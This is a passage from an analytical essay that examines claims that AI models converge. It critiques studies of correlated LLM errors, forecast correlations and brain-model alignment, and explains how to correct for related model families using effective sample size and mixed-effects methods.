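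| Models agree because they have learned the structure of the world | Can't be tested this way | Can't be tested this way | Not tested |

The best-supported version of the convergence claim is that as vision and language models improve, they agree more on which pictures and captions belong near each other. The agreement may extend to some global structure, but the models could still differ greatly.

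The claim that language and vision models learn "a shared statistical model of reality" is much stronger than the claim that their representations agree. The evidence fits equally well with a shared statistical model of what people photograph and write about, in which case the agreement would be partly inherited from the people who produced the data.

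## Counting independent models: correlated errors and brain comparisons

Huh and colleagues' claim that better models agree more is based on surveys of dozens of models, and such surveys usually count every model as a separate case. Research on models' mistakes also counts models this way. Two models that both answer a question correctly may agree only because the answer is true, but a shared mistake needs another explanation.

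### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). Helm questions have three wrong options, while most HuggingFace questions have nine.

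| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% | 100% |

The random rates are too low a baseline for independent models, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose one of three wrong options accounts for 70% of all errors and the other two account for 15% each. Two models that err independently will then agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Much of the 60% agreement on Helm could therefore come from the questions.

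Some pairs of models agree much more than others, which tempting wrong answers can't easily explain. Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement depends on the models' developers, architectures and accuracy.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy with different developers | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same architecture | not consistently known | +7.6 points |
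| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more. Together, the recorded features explained 34% of the variation in agreement on HuggingFace and 61% on Helm.

These results support what other researchers call the component-sharing hypothesis, that models with common parts make correlated errors. But "same architecture" covers two kinds of shared ancestry. Two models with the Llama architecture may descend from the same base model, or they may have started from different random weights, as LLaMA and Llama 2 did. The HuggingFace models' weights are open, so one could test them for a common origin and estimate the effects of shared weights and shared architecture separately.

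The estimates are also less certain than they look. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, and each model appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model affects hundreds of data points. Kim and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points for the effect of architecture, but a regression that ignores the overlap between pairs will produce standard errors that are too small.

### Why accurate models agree more

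The link between accuracy and agreement remains after the regression controls for developer and, on HuggingFace, for architecture and size. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging in their outputs. This would fit the contravariance principle if models that solve hard questions in similar ways also fail in similar ways.

However, the regression can account only for recorded ancestry. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the Google and Writer models, so the regression treats them as unrelated models from different developers.

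Developers rarely publish their training data either. The most accurate models may have learned from more of the same web pages and textbooks, or from the outputs of the same few teacher models, so accuracy would partly indicate how much training data two models share. The effect of accuracy was smaller on HuggingFace, where the regression includes architecture, than on Helm, where it doesn't. This difference is consistent with unrecorded ancestry contributing to the effect, but the leaderboards also differ in their models and questions.

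Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 questions, and every model picks the right option on them and is marked wrong. Two weak models also both err on 380 other questions and choose the same wrong option on a third of these. They then agree on (20 + 127)/400, or about 37%, of the questions both are marked wrong on. Two strong models both err on only 20 other questions and again agree on a third, so their agreement is (20 + 7)/40, or about 67%, even though their real errors are no more alike than the weak models'. Checking the key for questions on which most of the best models are marked wrong would show how much this matters.

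### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three companies' models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

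Some models may have learned the outcomes in training. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

The bigger problem is that every model's error contains the same outcome. Consider two forecasters who know nothing and choose their probabilities independently of each other and of the outcome. The correlation between their errors is

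$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o)+\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

where *o* is the outcome and *p* is a forecaster's probability, with the same variance for both forecasters. If half the outcomes are yes, Var(*o*) is 0.25. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.25, Var(*p*) is 0.0625, and *r* is 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8. Two people guessing at random could therefore match the models' result.

The models did better than guessing, but a correlation of 0.77 is not evidence of a common source. Spiro compares it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters from earlier work. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. Alternatively, one could correlate the models' probabilities separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, which removes the effect of the common outcome. Kim and colleagues'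 third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, has a similar weakness because they subtracted the same human rating from every model's score.

All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests the models may be similar because of overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and their shared transformer design, but doesn't try to separate these factors.

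The models may have inherited some of their biases from people. The topics on which Metaculus forecasters were most biased before the release of ChatGPT were largely those on which the models are biased now (correlation 0.87). But that correlation is based on only five topics and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). For the 60 questions that resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28.

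### Near-duplicates and a preference for "A"

Models that lack the same piece of knowledge should fail together on every question that requires it. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that the same models got wrong, in data from 24 models from ten families answering 500 multiple-choice questions. Answers are also correlated because strong models get most questions right and weak ones get many wrong, so Ali compared the real answers with simulations in which models differ only in one general skill.

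The largest remaining pattern came from models' preferences for certain answer letters, not from their knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B's preference was especially strong, and it answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Such preferences could also contribute to the agreement that Kim and colleagues found, since two models that choose "A" on questions they can't answer will often choose the same wrong option.

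To remove the effect of these guesses, Ali gave each question four times, with the right answer at a different letter each time, and counted it as correct only if the model was right all four times. A model that guesses with fixed preferences succeeds with probability

$$p_A\,p_B\,p_C\,p_D\le\left(\tfrac14\right)^4=\tfrac1{256}$$

because the four preferences add up to 1 and their product is highest when they are equal.

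A small excess of correlated answers remained, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the simulation. Before running this test, Ali had listed groups of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. There were 24 ways to keep only one model from each group, and the excess was not significant in any of them. It stayed significant in all 24 trials that instead removed five other models at random. Later analysis traced the excess mainly to two pairs: Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, and Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini.

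The result is fragile, since removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also made the excess non-significant, as did leaving out the 217 questions with at least one unreadable reply. Ali didn't test why the models in each pair fail together. Even so, anyone who surveys a few dozen models should check whether their result depends on one or two pairs of near-duplicates.

### Brain scans and 630 models

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the photographs and the language models received captions. The researchers used a version of CKA to compare layers about three quarters of the way through each model with 180 regions of the cortex, then averaged the scores of the best-matching 5% of regions.

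Among the language models, this brain score correlated at 0.89 with performance on a leaderboard of reasoning and knowledge tests, and among the vision models it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues call this convergent evolution and, like Fu and colleagues, compare it to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods.

No network inherited its weights from a brain, so networks and brains don't share ancestry in that way. But the language models learned from text that people wrote, and the captions in the experiment describe what people noticed in the photographs. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, the 2026 conference version, states in its abstract that the language results reflect "visual-semantic alignment", since the brain activity was a response to pictures.

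The correlation of 0.89 also depends on how many independent language models there were. The reported p-value, below 7.5 × 10⁻¹³, is what the standard formula gives for 36 independent cases. But the 36 models come from only six families:

| Family | Models |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 14 |
| Gemma | 8 |
| Llama, including two Tulu models | 6 |
| Mistral | 5 |
| Phi | 2 |
| InternLM | 1 |

Some of these models are very close relatives. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta pruned Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B from the same model. The vision models include similar repetitions. For example, the study's diagram of them lists EfficientViT-B2 at least three times.

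The 2026 conference presentation *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* reports a control for model size but none for model family. Accounting for size reduced the correlation to 0.54 for language models and 0.31 for vision models. The presentation also reports that models' patterns of similarity to the brain cluster by architecture. Related models therefore resemble each other in the trait the study measures, which is a good reason not to count them as independent.

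### The effective number of models

Statisticians measure the loss of information from related cases with an effective sample size. Suppose a survey includes *n* models in equal families of *m*, and the correlation between members of a family is ρ. Averaging *m* unrelated values divides their variance by *m*. With related values, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

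because each value also varies together with the *m* − 1 others in its family. The models therefore carry as much information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 36 models in six families of six, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, this is 36/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 7.2.

| Within-family correlation | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 |
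| 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 6 |

Adding more models from the same families provides little extra information. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of models from six families would carry only as much information as 6/0.8 = 7.5 independent models. A single model from a new, unrelated family would add more information than all of those extra models.

This formula is for estimating an average. For a correlation between two traits, such as performance and brain score, the product of the two traits' within-family correlations replaces ρ. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the effective number is 8.6. But the real families are unequal in size, and the 14 Qwen models dominate, so the effective number is only about five by the first formula and six by the second.

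If we assume roughly seven independent models, the correlation of 0.89 between performance and brain score has a p-value of about 0.007. It would still be statistically significant, though far less certain than reported. The correlation of 0.54 after accounting for size would no longer be significant, since its p-value would rise from about 0.0008 with 36 independent models to about 0.27 with seven.

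The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the true correlation may be much lower. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-72B belong to the same family but differ greatly in performance. For traits that depend mostly on size, members of a family may be almost as different as unrelated models, and the effective number would be closer to 36. The six families may also overlap in their training data, in which case the effective number could be below six.

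Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market shows the practical effect of correlated models. Each firm picks a model at random to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms instead chose applicants independently at random, 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models, the figure was about 20%. About 5.6 independent firms would leave the same share without an interview, since 0.75^5.6 is roughly 0.2. Part of this overlap is reasonable, because some applicants are unsuitable for the job. Some firms would also have picked the same model, which adds to the overlap.

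### Correcting for family

The simplest correction is to average the models in each family and correlate the averages. It needs only a family label for each model, but it leaves six data points and can hide a real relationship. Suppose every family has a small model with a performance of 10 and a brain score of 0.05, and a large one with a performance of 50 and a brain score of 0.15. The better model has the higher brain score in every family, but all six families average 30 and 0.10, so the averages show no relationship.

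A mixed-effects model keeps every model in the analysis and estimates the relationships between and within families separately:

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta_b\,\bar x_i+\beta_w\,(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)+u_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is the brain score of model *j* in family *i*, *x* is the model's performance, and *x̄* is the family's average performance. *u* is a shift shared by the whole family, and ε is the remaining variation. β<sub>b</sub> measures whether families with higher average performance have higher brain scores, and β<sub>w</sub> measures whether higher-performing models within a family do. In the example with equal averages, β<sub>w</sub> would capture the relationship that doesn't appear in the averages.

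Linguists use similar methods because related languages inherit their grammar from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) tests whether a language's use of prefixes or suffixes correlates with its use of prepositions or postpositions. A statistical model that grouped languages into families fitted the data far better than one that treated them as independent. The correlation held across families, but this model couldn't determine whether it also held within them. A study of language models would need separate terms for the across-family and within-family correlations to test both.

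Mixed-effects models also need only family labels, but a simple one assumes that all members of a family are equally related. This is wrong for the Llama family, where Tulu-3-8B is much closer to Llama-3.1-8B than to Llama-3.3-70B. Six families are very few for estimating how much families differ.

Felsenstein's independent contrasts can account for these different degrees of kinship, but they require a tree with branch lengths. For fine-tuned models, one could measure branch length by the amount of further training. If the sample includes both a base model and its descendant, the base model's own branch has length zero, and the contrast between the two is their difference divided by √*v*, where *v* is the length of the descendant's branch.

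Shen and colleagues report two such comparisons. Tulu-3-8B has higher performance and a higher brain score than Llama-3.1-8B. A version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned with SimPO has lower performance and a lower brain score than the original. Both results fit the overall correlation, and a difference in size can't explain either. But two comparisons would both go in the expected direction a quarter of the time by chance.

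A tree can't easily connect the six families, because models that started from separate random weights inherit no weights from a common ancestor. One could add a deeper branch for shared training data, but nobody knows how long to make it. A tree also can't represent a student model that learned from two teachers.

| Method | What it needs to know about lineage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Family averages | Which family each model belongs to | Ignores differences within families |
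| Mixed-effects model | Which family each model belongs to | Usually treats all members as equally related |
| Independent contrasts | The tree and its branch lengths | Has no clear way to connect separate families |

All three methods give wrong answers if the assumed lineage is wrong, so the lineage should come from developers' records and tests of the weights, not from the models' names or outputs.

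### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following a single model through training, since its ancestry stays the same from one checkpoint to the next. Shen and colleagues did this with six Pythia language models and four MixNet vision models. Brain scores rose before performance did. In nine of ten cases, past brain scores helped predict later performance beyond what past performance predicted, while past performance helped predict later brain scores in only three. If the ten cases are these ten models, they come from only two families. A trait that rises first may also be an early by-product of training rather than, as Shen and colleagues suggest, a stepping stone to better performance.

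*From Language to Cognition* (2025) compared 34 training checkpoints from models of eight sizes with activity in the brain's language network. The models' similarity to the brain mostly tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules, and its correlation with next-word prediction faded once the models surpassed human proficiency. This fits poorly with a general rule that better models are more like the brain, although the two studies used different brain data and measures of performance.

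In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained their own family of vision transformers, systematically varying the model, its training and its data. This approach can show which change makes a network more like the brain, which is hard to infer from models that differ in many ways at once. But all the networks come from one basic recipe, so they count as a single case when judging how other designs would respond, just as networks that differ only in their seeds do.
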